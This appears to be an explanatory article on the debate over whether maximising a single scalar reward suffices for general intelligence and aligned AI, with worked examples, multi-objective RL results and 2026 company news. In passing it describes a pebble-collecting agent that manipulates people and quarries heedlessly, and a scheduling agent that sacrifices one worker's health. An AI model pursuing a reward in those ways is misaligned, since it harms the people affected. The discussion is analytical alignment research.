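# Whether scalar reward is enough for general intelligence and aligned behaviour

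## What a scalar reward is and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) proposed that pursuing one such signal in a rich enough environment can account for all the abilities that people call intelligence, from perception to language. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They accept that intelligence has to do with maximising reward, but they deny that the reward can be a single number and add that a powerful system built on a single number would be dangerous.

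### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of four squares. From left to right, they are a stairwell, the robot's starting square, a middle square and its charging dock. At every step the robot can move left, move right or wait.

The agent is the program that chooses the robot's moves, and everything else is the environment. Silver and colleagues count only the part that makes decisions as the agent, so the robot's own wheels and sensors belong to the environment. The state is the situation the agent faces, here the square the robot is on, and the actions are its three possible moves. After each action the environment returns a reward, which in this example is +1 for a step onto the dock, −1 for a step into the stairwell and 0 for anything else. The run ends when the robot reaches the dock or the stairwell.

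The return is the total reward over time, usually with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight to the dock gets 0 for its first step and 0.9 × 1 for its second, a return of 0.9. One that waits forever gets 0, and one that steps left gets −1. Discounting also keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Some definitions of return instead use a plain sum over a fixed number of steps or the average reward per step.

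A policy is a rule that says how the agent acts in each situation. With three actions on each of two squares, the corridor allows nine deterministic policies. One reaches the dock and earns 0.9. Five never reach the dock or the stairs and earn 0. The other three send the robot down the stairs and earn −1; they differ only in what it would do on the middle square, which it never reaches. This ranking is the policy ordering that the reward implies. When chance is involved, the agent maximises the expected (average) return. If the floor is slippery and one in ten attempted moves to the right takes the robot left instead, always going right is worth about 0.68, still well above the 0 earned by waiting.

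The reward in the corridor is scalar because it is one number. Suppose the owner also cares how much battery the robot uses. A vector reward would report two numbers, one for the dock and one for energy. To get a scalar, somebody has to combine them, for example by subtracting a fixed penalty for every move. This step is called scalarisation. The size of the penalty can change the best policy. At 0.1 per move, going to the dock is worth 0.71 and remains the best policy. At 0.5, it is worth −0.05, and the best policy is to stand still.

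*Reward is enough* is about scalar reward, although its central statement does not call reward scalar. That omission led some readers of the critique to suspect a straw man. Vamplew and colleagues point out that Silver and colleagues define a reward as a special scalar observation, and elsewhere present a scalar signal as able to represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse preferences.

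A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, as it does in the corridor. If the owner wanted to reward the robot for reaching the dock only when it had never turned back on the way, the reward would also depend on the past. A common remedy is state augmentation, which adds a record of the past to what the agent treats as its state. Here, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot has turned back would be enough. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only Markovian rewards, partly because they are standard in the field and partly because a reward over whole histories becomes harder to learn as the histories grow.

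Scalar and Markovian are separate restrictions on reward, and the two sides do not always impose both. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues let the environment's response, including the reward, depend on the entire history of the interaction, so a scalar reward need not be Markovian. Many of the theorems that critics cite concern rewards that are both scalar and Markovian, so they do not automatically apply to the wider class of rewards that the paper allows.

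### Three claims that travel together

The reward hypothesis, the oldest of the claims, dates from 2004 and comes from Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports it as the claim that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. On this view, any goal can be expressed as a reward, such that pursuing the goal is the same as maximising that reward's expected total. Whether an agent could learn from that reward, or whether anyone could find it, is a separate question.

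The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about the abilities that arise implicitly when an agent pursues any one goal. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing it with Sutton's hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent all goals. They also distinguish it from the weaker claim that a reward can in principle encode any behaviour if somebody chooses it for that purpose, for example by rewarding the agent each time it identifies an object correctly. They make the much stronger claim that an ordinary goal, such as relieving a squirrel's hunger, produces abilities that nobody specifically rewarded, because the squirrel cannot eat well without them.

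The alignment claim is that pursuing one scalar reward can produce aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that serves what people want and stays within limits they would accept. Vamplew and colleagues treat this question separately from the one about intelligence. They think that even if a scalar reward were sufficient for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad competence of a human being, it would still be the wrong way to build one because of the risk of unsafe or unethical conduct. They titled a forum post about their paper *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

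Each of these claims could be true while another is false. If the reward hypothesis is true, some reward captures the wishes of the corridor robot's owner perfectly, but the robot still needs only enough intelligence to move right twice. A reward can therefore express a goal well without producing any significant abilities, if the environment demands none. Alignment does not follow either, because the right reward may exist without anyone being able to write it down. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to decide how large a penalty to assign to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them, so a designer who does not know where the agent will operate may be unable to choose the right reward.

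If the reward hypothesis is false, the reward-is-enough hypothesis could still be true, since it needs only some suitable goal, not every goal, and Silver and colleagues expect that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities. An agent might become highly capable by pursuing food even though no Markovian reward can capture the instruction "always move in the same direction". The alignment claim could also be true, provided that a reward can express the goals that matter for safety. Much of the later argument concerns this condition, since critics contend that a single number handles caution, hard limits and the preservation of options badly.

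*Reward is enough* describes an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects and might end up persuading people to help, quarrying for stone and building a corporation. The paper offers this as evidence that even a trivial reward may demand great ability. The example also shows how a system could be very capable without being aligned, since its reward takes no account of how the quarrying affects anyone else. The corridor robot, by contrast, does exactly what its owner wants but has almost no intelligence. Good conduct in narrow systems with a single reward is therefore weak evidence about general ones.

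The claims are connected. Bowling and colleagues cite the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If that definition is right and the reward hypothesis holds, solving reinforcement learning would be enough for building artificial intelligence. This argument relies on reward being able to express every goal. Silver and colleagues argue more directly, from the abilities an agent needs to pursue almost any goal in a complex world.

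### What it means for a reward to express a task

The reward hypothesis needs one more clarification before anyone can test it, because "expressing a task" can mean two things. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. Alice must settle what she counts as a task before she can ask whether a reward conveys it to Bob.

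One way to define a task is as a single desired policy. A reward then expresses the task if that policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Almost any task defined this way can be expressed. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) do this by assigning a reward of 0 to the desired actions in each state and −1 to all others. An agent that takes only desired actions gets a return of 0, the highest possible, and an agent that takes any other action gets less. A reward of +1 for each desired action and −1 for all others works equally well if the task never ends. If the task can end, this version can fail, because a wrong action that prolongs the run may earn enough extra +1s to outweigh its −1.

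Even this recipe fails for a few tasks. No Markovian reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if all three throws earn the maximum, always throwing rock is optimal too. Nor can a Markovian reward capture the instruction to keep moving in one direction, whichever it is, because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is any mixture of the two. The recipe always works for a single policy that picks a definite action in each state, but this is not very informative, because the reward only restates the right action in each state, which its designer must already know.

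Alice may instead think of the task as a ranking of all policies. A reward then expresses the task only if the expected returns put every policy in the order she has in mind. Skalse and Abate prefer this stricter sense because training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, such as a robotics problem. It usually produces one of many imperfect policies, so the reward has to rank those correctly too. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view from a textbook grid world with a goal and a fire. Naming only the best route does not specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the starting point.

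The corridor is an example of what can go wrong. The desired move there is always to the right, so the recipe gives 0 for moving right and −1 for any other move. The table gives the returns of the corridor's policies under this reward and under the original one.

| Policy | Original reward | Recipe reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right again to the dock | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right, then back left, for ever | 0 | −4.7 |
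| Right, then wait for ever | 0 | −9 |
| Wait at the start for ever | 0 | −10 |
| Left, into the stairwell | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards make the trip to the dock optimal, so in the weaker sense they express the same task. Below the top row, they rank the policies very differently. Under the recipe, a robot that falls down the stairs receives one penalty and the run ends, while a robot that waits harmlessly is penalised at every step. If training failed to find the best policy, the recipe would favour the fall over the other policies.

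The stricter sense has its own weakness, because it is very demanding. A reward fails if it ranks any two policies wrongly, even policies that no training process would ever produce. A proof that no reward reproduces an ordering exactly also doesn't show how much harm the closest available reward would do. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this gap and leave for further work the question of how large the loss could become from replacing a goal that has several objectives with its best scalar approximation.

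### Who holds which position

Silver and colleagues assert the reward-is-enough hypothesis. They don't go as far as Sutton's hypothesis, claiming only that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, and their central claim is about abilities, not safety. Vamplew and colleagues reject the reward-is-enough hypothesis in its scalar form. They accept that one number is enough for knowledge and learning and for imitation, but dispute, in whole or in part, that it is enough for the other listed abilities. They also reject the claim that scalar reward is enough for alignment, and want rewards with several components for both intelligence and alignment.

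Skalse and Abate attacked Sutton's hypothesis most directly in a workshop paper, *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. They argued that scalar, Markovian rewards cannot express three natural classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks that call for caution about risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. In their 2024 paper, they limited this claim to most tasks in these classes. Abel and colleagues found many tasks that a Markovian reward can express and some that it cannot.

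Bowling and colleagues state the conditions on preferences under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it true or false. This shifts the disagreement to what should count as a goal. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as its third dogma, but grants that it does not deserve the name because its original purpose was to organise thinking about goals. The paper still argues that anyone who accepts the hypothesis as true must leave out goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

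## The case that maximising reward is enough

Researchers have usually treated the abilities that make up intelligence as separate problems, each with its own measure of success. For example, they score a vision system on the pictures it labels correctly and a parser on the sentences it analyses correctly. Silver and colleagues propose reward as a single measure for all these abilities. They argue that in a complicated enough world, an agent cannot collect much reward of any kind unless it has most of them.

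### One goal, many abilities

"Reward Is Enough" first gives the example of a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To keep hunger low, its brain has to recognise good nuts, control the paws that handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places later. The squirrel also needs some social skill, because bluffing about its hiding places helps it lose less food to thieves.

The same argument applies to a kitchen robot whose reward is the cleanliness of the kitchen, which a person might judge in occasional inspections. The robot must tell dirty plates from clean ones despite glare and clutter, and remember where things go. Following conversation would help it predict the next mess, and persuading young children to spill less would keep the kitchen cleaner.

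Both examples use the same argument. Success in the natural world requires many abilities, and success is defined as accumulating reward, so any behaviour that maximises reward in such a world exhibits those abilities. Since the second premise is a definition, the argument depends on the first, which is false of simple worlds such as the four-square corridor.

The choice of reward matters much less to this argument. If the squirrel maximised its lifespan or minimised its pain, it would still need to see, climb and handle objects, and so would a kitchen robot that maximised its owner's praise. In the extreme case, the pebble collector would have to tell round stones from others, find its way to beaches and understand how tides move the stones, as well as persuade helpers and quarry stone.

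Silver and colleagues think that this view also explains more than studying skills separately does. Testing whether an animal can tell crocodiles from logs measures a skill but doesn't explain why the animal would have it. An animal that maximises its survival has a reason to tell them apart, and a mistake threatens its survival more when it is swimming than when it is walking. Since all its abilities serve that one goal, the view also explains how they fit together.

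"Reward is enough" argues that maximising reward can also produce social skill. Game theorists often define this skill through a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In rock paper scissors, the equilibrium is to throw each with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent throws rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, always throwing paper wins half the games and loses only a quarter. An agent that maximises reward and treats other agents as part of its environment will find and exploit this weakness, and it will go back to mixing its throws if the opponent adapts.

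The same reasoning applies to language. An animal that understands a warning avoids harm, and one that can negotiate for food eats more. An agent living one long life in a varied world has many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. On this account, pursuing a single reward through that life should be enough to produce the flexibility that people call general intelligence, without a battery of different tests.

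### AlphaZero as evidence

Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board games Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Its reward is 0 at every move until the last, when it receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, used different techniques for each, and then struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero pursued only wins, yet it discovered new openings and learned to balance territory against influence, which nobody had managed to formalise satisfactorily. In chess, the same method produced different abilities, including an understanding of king safety.

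The program also learned to play safe when ahead, because its reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move leads to a 20-point win nine times in ten and to a loss otherwise, while another leads to a one-point win 99 times in 100 and to a loss otherwise. The first move has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the second 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the program chooses the second.

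Silver and colleagues make two separate proposals, and both need evidence. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what maximising reward involves, however the agent comes to do it. They also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice acquire the abilities of intelligence if their environment is rich enough. AlphaZero is consistent with both proposals, as are the programs they cite that learned Atari games from the score and the robots that learned to grip objects from successful grips. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and they concede that all their examples are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

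### Which environment, which reward, which data

The paper closes by answering common questions. One is which environment would produce the most intelligent behaviour. Silver and colleagues reply that their hypothesis does not depend on the details of the environment. Teachers, toys and libraries shape what a child learns, but the human brain acquires sophisticated abilities in any culture. Another question is whether only a carefully designed reward could work, and they answer with the example of an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles.

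"Reward is enough" suggests that learning offline, from a large fixed set of records rather than by trial and error, works only for problems that the records already largely solve. For example, even a very large set of records of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can look for the gaps in its knowledge that matter most at the moment, try something and correct itself.

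"Reward is enough" claims that a scalar reward can represent goals that seem to need more than one number, such as weighted objectives and attitudes to risk. It notes that a person can also supply the reward through ratings or plain comments, which allows for goals as fuzzy as "I'll know it when I see it". It treats research on multiple objectives or on risk as the study of special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also solve.

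A scalar reward can express a cautious goal. Suppose an agent can have 4 units of food for certain or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. If the reward is the amount of food, the coin toss is worth 5 on average and the agent gambles. If the reward is the square root of the amount, the certain food is worth 2 and the coin toss about 1.6, so the agent plays safe. In a longer task the square root has to apply to the total, so the reward depends on what the agent has already collected, which the paper's definition permits. This approach works when caution amounts to maximising the average of some function of the total. Silver and colleagues do not show that every kind of caution has this form, or that a weighted sum captures every way of caring about several things.

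### Is the claim circular?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Roitblat calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. On his reading, Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that achievement by reward, and then explain intelligence by reward maximisation. He compares them to the student in Molière's play who says that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

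Part of this argument is true by definition, because it defines success in terms of reward. But the claim that a squirrel cannot eat well without memory is empirical, and a creature that prospers in a complicated world without such abilities would refute it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, came close to refuting it by pointing out that plants dominate the Earth by biomass. If reproductive success is a reward, as Silver and colleagues suggest, then plants have accumulated a great deal of it without intelligence.

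The likely reply is that an agent's body is part of its environment, so a rooted organism with few possible actions has a much less rich environment than a squirrel in the same wood. This is reasonable, but it weakens the hypothesis as a prediction. Roitblat's complaint is justified if an environment counts as rich only when it turns out to require intelligence. Answering the complaint would require a definition, given in advance, of what makes an environment rich enough, and Silver and colleagues do not provide one.

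Glukhov finds a similar difficulty with people. A typical innovator can expect little or no gain, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, yet people keep starting companies. If a sense of calling is added to the reward, it becomes impossible to identify what entrepreneurs maximise or how they know they are maximising it. This is a serious problem for explaining human behaviour by reward, but a less serious one for building machines, because the designer chooses the reward and knows what it is.

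Both critics also see the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by past rewards and punishments. Roitblat recalls Noam Chomsky's attack on its leading figure, B. F. Skinner. If someone looked at a painting and said "Dutch", Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had previously earned a reward for that word, although the person might equally have said "crooked" or suggested lunch. Silver and colleagues anticipate the comparison, arguing that a reinforcement learning agent, unlike the agent behaviourists described, can build and use an internal state. Glukhov replies that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but gave them a secondary role.

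Glukhov may well be right about the ancestry, but that does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Chomsky's example is evidence against a theory in which each response must have been rewarded before. An agent with memory and a model of the world can say something new because it predicts a good result, just as AlphaZero plays moves it has never played before. The hypothesis could still be wrong about language, but for some other reason.

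### How much the designers supply

Roitblat's more concrete objection is that AlphaZero's designers supplied much of what it needed to play. They gave it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move. AlphaZero never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns or that it could not pile up the stones. He adds that nothing suggests it could learn Monopoly. Glukhov compares AlphaZero to a set of matchboxes that learns Hexapawn, a game with six pawns, by associating each move with the chance of winning, and holds that the difference is only quantitative.

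Silver and colleagues can answer in two ways. First, their hypothesis is about the problem an agent faces, not how the agent is built, and they accept innate knowledge where learning would come too late, as for a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion. The second and better answer is that the same general method produced different abilities in Go and chess, so the method alone cannot account for the differences. AlphaZero therefore shows that an agent can learn a great deal by maximising reward once people have chosen how to represent the problem. It does not show that maximising reward could produce the representation, which Roitblat thinks a general agent must find for itself.

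He also argues that reward can only select among actions that already exist. Glukhov gives an example of what selection might miss, in which an organism protects a signal against errors by sending N copies of it. He writes the net benefit as proportional to −αf^N − βN, where f is roughly the chance of an error in each copy, α is the weight on errors and β is the penalty for each copy. With f = 0.1, α = 100 and β = 1, two copies are best, scoring −3 against −11 for one and −3.1 for three. If errors matter ten times as much, the best number rises to three. Trial and error can find this number, but Glukhov says it will never find a block code, which sends the data once with a short summary that lets the receiver repair damage. He calls the choice of N an optimisation and the block code an invention, and he attributes inventions only to human beings.

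The conclusion is too strong because the example lets the agent choose only N. An agent that chooses symbols or instructions one at a time can, in principle, write any code, including a block code, even though each choice is among familiar options. AlphaZero's new openings are an example, since every move in them was already legal. Search is still a problem, because the number of possible sequences grows so fast that an agent able to express an invention has little assurance of finding it.

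### No guarantee on speed

Silver and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee on how much experience an agent will need, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Suppose an agent must open a lock with a six-digit code, and the reward is 1 for the right code and 0 for any other. This reward specifies the goal perfectly, but each wrong guess rules out only that code, so the agent needs about 500,000 attempts on average.

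They reply that an agent can learn from more than reward. It can learn to associate features of its surroundings with later reward, so that a squirrel can use the sight of an oak tree as a sign of food long before it eats an acorn. It can also learn to predict what it will observe and plan with those predictions, and it can watch other agents. None of these methods works on the lock, because nothing in its surroundings gives information about the code, but natural environments seldom lack such clues.

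The reply is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on the learning method rather than the reward, and the paper deliberately leaves the details of that method open. It also limits the meaning of "enough". Maximising reward could be a sufficient description of the goal, and the hypothesis could be true, even if every known way of pursuing that goal from scratch required an impossible amount of experience.

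### Language models and the second version of the argument

Language models raise a different difficulty, because they acquired a broad range of abilities by learning to predict the next piece of a text, before anyone trained them with a reward. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this success in 2021. They argued that prediction helps a system understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing actions, and that a system that imitates people may be limited to what people already do.

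Silver and Sutton (2025) concede more in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They credit language models with "a sweeping level of generality" and accept that imitating people is enough to reproduce many human capabilities competently. They also admit that earlier reinforcement learning agents did not progress from simulated problems with precise rewards to the open-ended real world, and that researchers largely abandoned the approach in favour of human data. These concessions are compatible with the 2021 hypothesis, which holds that reward is sufficient for broad ability, not that it is necessary. The conjecture that trial and error is the natural route looks weaker, because the broadest systems got their generality from human data.

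Silver and colleagues do not want their hypothesis to rest on purpose-built rewards, such as a reward for naming objects. A reward for predicting text resembles these, so language models do not clearly support the hypothesis, even if a defender counts each correct prediction as a reward.

Silver and Sutton instead argue that imitation has a ceiling. The best human data will soon run out, they claim, and no human data contains discoveries that people have yet to make. A system trained on human reasoning also inherits its mistakes: 5,000 years ago it might have explained physical events by spirits. Nor does it help much, in their view, to reward a system according to an expert's opinion of its proposals, because it cannot then discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want grounded rewards, which measure consequences. An expert's verdict on a cake recipe is a prejudgement, while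 the report of somebody who has eaten the cake is grounded. (They also sketch a way for users to adjust such rewards, as a means of keeping agents aligned.)

Silver and Sutton's main evidence that reward adds something to human data is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. They describe it as the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a model given the right incentives developed problem-solving strategies without explicit instruction. Programming systems now learn by running their code and observing what happens, whereas earlier ones relied mainly on human examples.

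This is good evidence that reward can take a system beyond the examples it started with. But it comes from people with a stake in the answer, and mostly from fields where a machine can check the result, which are more like Go than like a kitchen. AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models began with human proofs or human text, so their successes do not show that reward could have supplied the breadth they got from that material. Roitblat's question about what the designers provide therefore applies here too, on a larger scale. Silver and Sutton can reply that people are part of an agent's environment, as they are of a dog's, but this makes it harder to say what reward accomplishes by itself.

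### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since founded companies to pursue the approach. Silver left DeepMind for Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first-stage investment ever made in Europe. Three of its new "cofounders" worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply computing power for what it calls "superlearners", according to Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. The funding shows that investors expect a lot from the approach, but it is not evidence that the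 approach works.

Sutton started Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He had outlined his plan and restated the reward hypothesis in a talk the year before. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent whose components all keep learning and which continually creates its own abstractions. If the design worked, it would meet Roitblat's demand for an agent that forms its own representations. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton also holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations, and he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab* recounts his argument in June that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs.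 AlphaProof is consistent with this argument, since it relies on a formal checker to evaluate its outputs.

The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) summarises an early technical result published by Oak Lab. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, adjusts all of the network's parameters in response to each error, so the network learns noise along with useful patterns. Sutton and Javed's method selectively credits the signals that help with prediction. In their own tests, it learned the real pattern where the standard method failed to distinguish it from noise. It learns from a stream of experience, one step at a time, without storing data. The lab eventually aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

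The experiment is relevant to how fast agents learn, which the 2021 paper left open. Sutton now calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". The experiment does not test whether an agent pursuing one ordinary reward in a rich world would develop language or social skill.

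## The case for several rewards instead of one

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may have several objectives, but they think a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and colleagues disagree. They point out that the paper itself suggests several rewards for a squirrel, such as survival, reproduction and freedom from pain, and that an agent with a scalar reward must pursue either one of these or a fixed mixture. They argue that a weighted sum fixes the trade-off in advance, means some trade-offs cannot be reached, and forces the agent to relearn when priorities change. They also argue from animal motivation and safety, but their computational argument about weighted sums does not depend on either.

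### Three mines

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mining company that wants two minerals, say copper and zinc, and can send its equipment to one of three mines. Suppose that in one season the copper mine yields 10 tonnes of copper and no zinc, the zinc mine yields 10 tonnes of zinc and no copper, and the mixed mine yields 4 tonnes of each. The three policies then have value vectors (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4).

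Linear scalarisation multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Suppose a copper mine yields 10 tonnes of copper, a zinc mine yields 10 tonnes of zinc, and a mixed mine yields 4 tonnes of each. If copper has weight w, the copper mine scores 10w, the zinc mine 10(1 − w) and the mixed mine 4. At least one of the two weights is always 0.5 or more, so either the copper mine or the zinc mine always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the mixed mine, although an owner with a customer for each metal might well prefer it. If the mixed mine yielded 6 tonnes of each, equal weights would select it.

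The mixed mine is still a reasonable choice because it is on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. All three mines are on the front, because moving from any one to any other gains some of one mineral and loses some of the other. On a graph with copper on one axis and zinc on the other, the front bends inwards at the mixed mine. Vamplew and colleagues call such a stretch a concave region, and no weighted sum of the objectives ranks the policies in it highest. A theorem by Skalse and Abate extends this point from the best policy to the ordering of all policies.

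### Averages and single episodes

The mixed mine is no longer on the Pareto front if the owner can choose between mines at random. Tossing a coin each season between the copper mine and the zinc mine yields 5 tonnes of each mineral on average, which is more of both than the mixed mine yields.

For long-run averages, this remedy works in general. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, the achievable averages form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Its corners correspond to policies that involve no chance, and each corner on the Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights. Even an owner with nonlinear preferences, as long as they always prefer more of any objective, can get the best possible result by mixing at most as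 many of these policies as there are objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) similarly reports that, with random policies, trying all possible weights finds every policy on the front.

However, a policy can maximise a weighted sum without being the only one that does. With equal weights, the copper mine, the zinc mine and every mixture of the two score 5. Training an agent on that sum doesn't favour tossing the coin, so the owner may end up with only copper.

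The coin also doesn't work for an owner who needs both minerals every season, because each season brings only one. To state this distinction exactly, researchers use a utility function u, which turns a vector into one score. G is the vector of totals from one episode (one complete run of the task), and E is the average over episodes. An owner who cares about averages maximises u(E[G]), the scalarised expected return, while an owner who cares about each episode maximises E[u(G)], the expected scalarised return. The table compares the two when u is the smaller of the two yields.

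| Policy | Weighted sum, equal weights | Smaller of the average yields | Average of each season's smaller yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper mine | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zinc mine | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed mine | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss each season | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a weighted sum, the order of averaging and scoring makes no difference, so the distinction appears only when u is nonlinear.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and wants low power use and short delays. Averages are the right measure for that company. They are also right for the commuter in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024), who wants to spend less time travelling and does best by car despite an occasional accident. But a patient who will undergo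 a treatment once cares about that single outcome. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate in any case.

An agent that acts many times within one episode can sometimes balance its rewards without choosing at random. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example in which the agent chooses repeatedly among rewards of (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking (1,1) is worth (10,10), while alternating between the other two is worth about (15.8, 14.2). The gap therefore matters most when the agent has to commit to one choice, as the mining company does for a season.

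A defender of scalar reward can still answer that the owner could give the agent no reward until the season ends, and then a reward equal to the smaller yield. This single number makes the mixed mine the only best choice, and Silver and colleagues' definition of reward permits it. Mertens and colleagues cite a general construction from 2023 that turns any problem of the form E[u(G)] into one with a scalar reward and the same best policy, by adding a record of the past to the state. So the three-mine example is a good argument against weighted sums, but not against scalar rewards in general.

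The agent needs a record of the rewards it has already collected. Suppose it must choose between (4,4) and (0,5), and u is again the smaller total. If it has collected (5,0) so far, it should take (0,5) and finish with (5,5). If it has collected (3,3), it should take (4,4) and finish with (7,7). Roijers and colleagues warn that adding such records can create so many states that the problem becomes intractable, so they may prefer a method designed for vectors even when the utility function is known.

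Goals about averages are harder to capture with a scalar reward. If a coin toss decides which of two policies to follow, the expected return is the average of the two policies' expected returns, so it cannot exceed the better one. No scalar reward for a single season can therefore make the coin toss the only best policy, even if the reward depends on everything that happened that season. The owner would have to treat many seasons as one long episode and reward the agent for how balanced the running total is.

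Mertens and colleagues think some problems need several of these measures at once. In their example, an employer assigns three workers of different skill to three toxic tasks each day for a month. Utility falls steeply once a worker's dose passes about 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. An agent trained on daily doses mostly kept the workers on tasks suited to their skill. An agent trained on each month's total rotated them and kept each worker's total near 400 units, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. An agent trained on long-run averages protected the two most skilled workers and sacrificed the third, who takes about 56 units a day on the worst task. An agent trained on all three measures sacrificed the third worker even more.

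Mertens and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They ran each experiment only three times and used a different learning algorithm for each measure, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms. Their result also weakens the idea that separate rewards are protective by themselves. The agent had a separate reward for each worker's dose, but with the utility function it still neglected one of the workers.

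### What learning algorithms find

The mines example shows which policies a weighted sum can make optimal. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests which trade-offs learning algorithms find in practice. In its first test environment, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure that becomes more valuable with distance, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The environment has ten best trade-offs between treasure and time, which lie on a concave front.

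Shah and Jeewa compared two ways of combining the objectives within Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One was a weighted sum. The other, Chebyshev scalarisation, measures how far each option falls short of an ideal point on each objective, weights those shortfalls, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10,10), it picks the mixed mine, whose largest weighted shortfall is 3, over the other two mines, at 5. Shah and Jeewa trained each version with 11 weightings for 400,000 steps and averaged the results over ten trials. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many undominated vectors at once and needs no weights.

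The weighted sum found two of the ten trade-offs, the nearest treasure and the farthest. Chebyshev scalarisation found three, and Pareto Q-learning found nine. Pareto Q-learning also settled after about 60,000 steps, while the other two methods took more than 150,000.

Chebyshev scalarisation's result is disappointing because the method can, in principle, pick out concave points. Roijers and colleagues describe a difficulty that may be partly responsible. Suppose an agent receives rewards of (0,3) and then (3,0), and the ideal is (3,3). The total matches the ideal, but under equal weights each step scored separately falls short by 1.5. Standard learning methods build up a return step by step, which fails when the scores of the steps do not add up to the score of the total.

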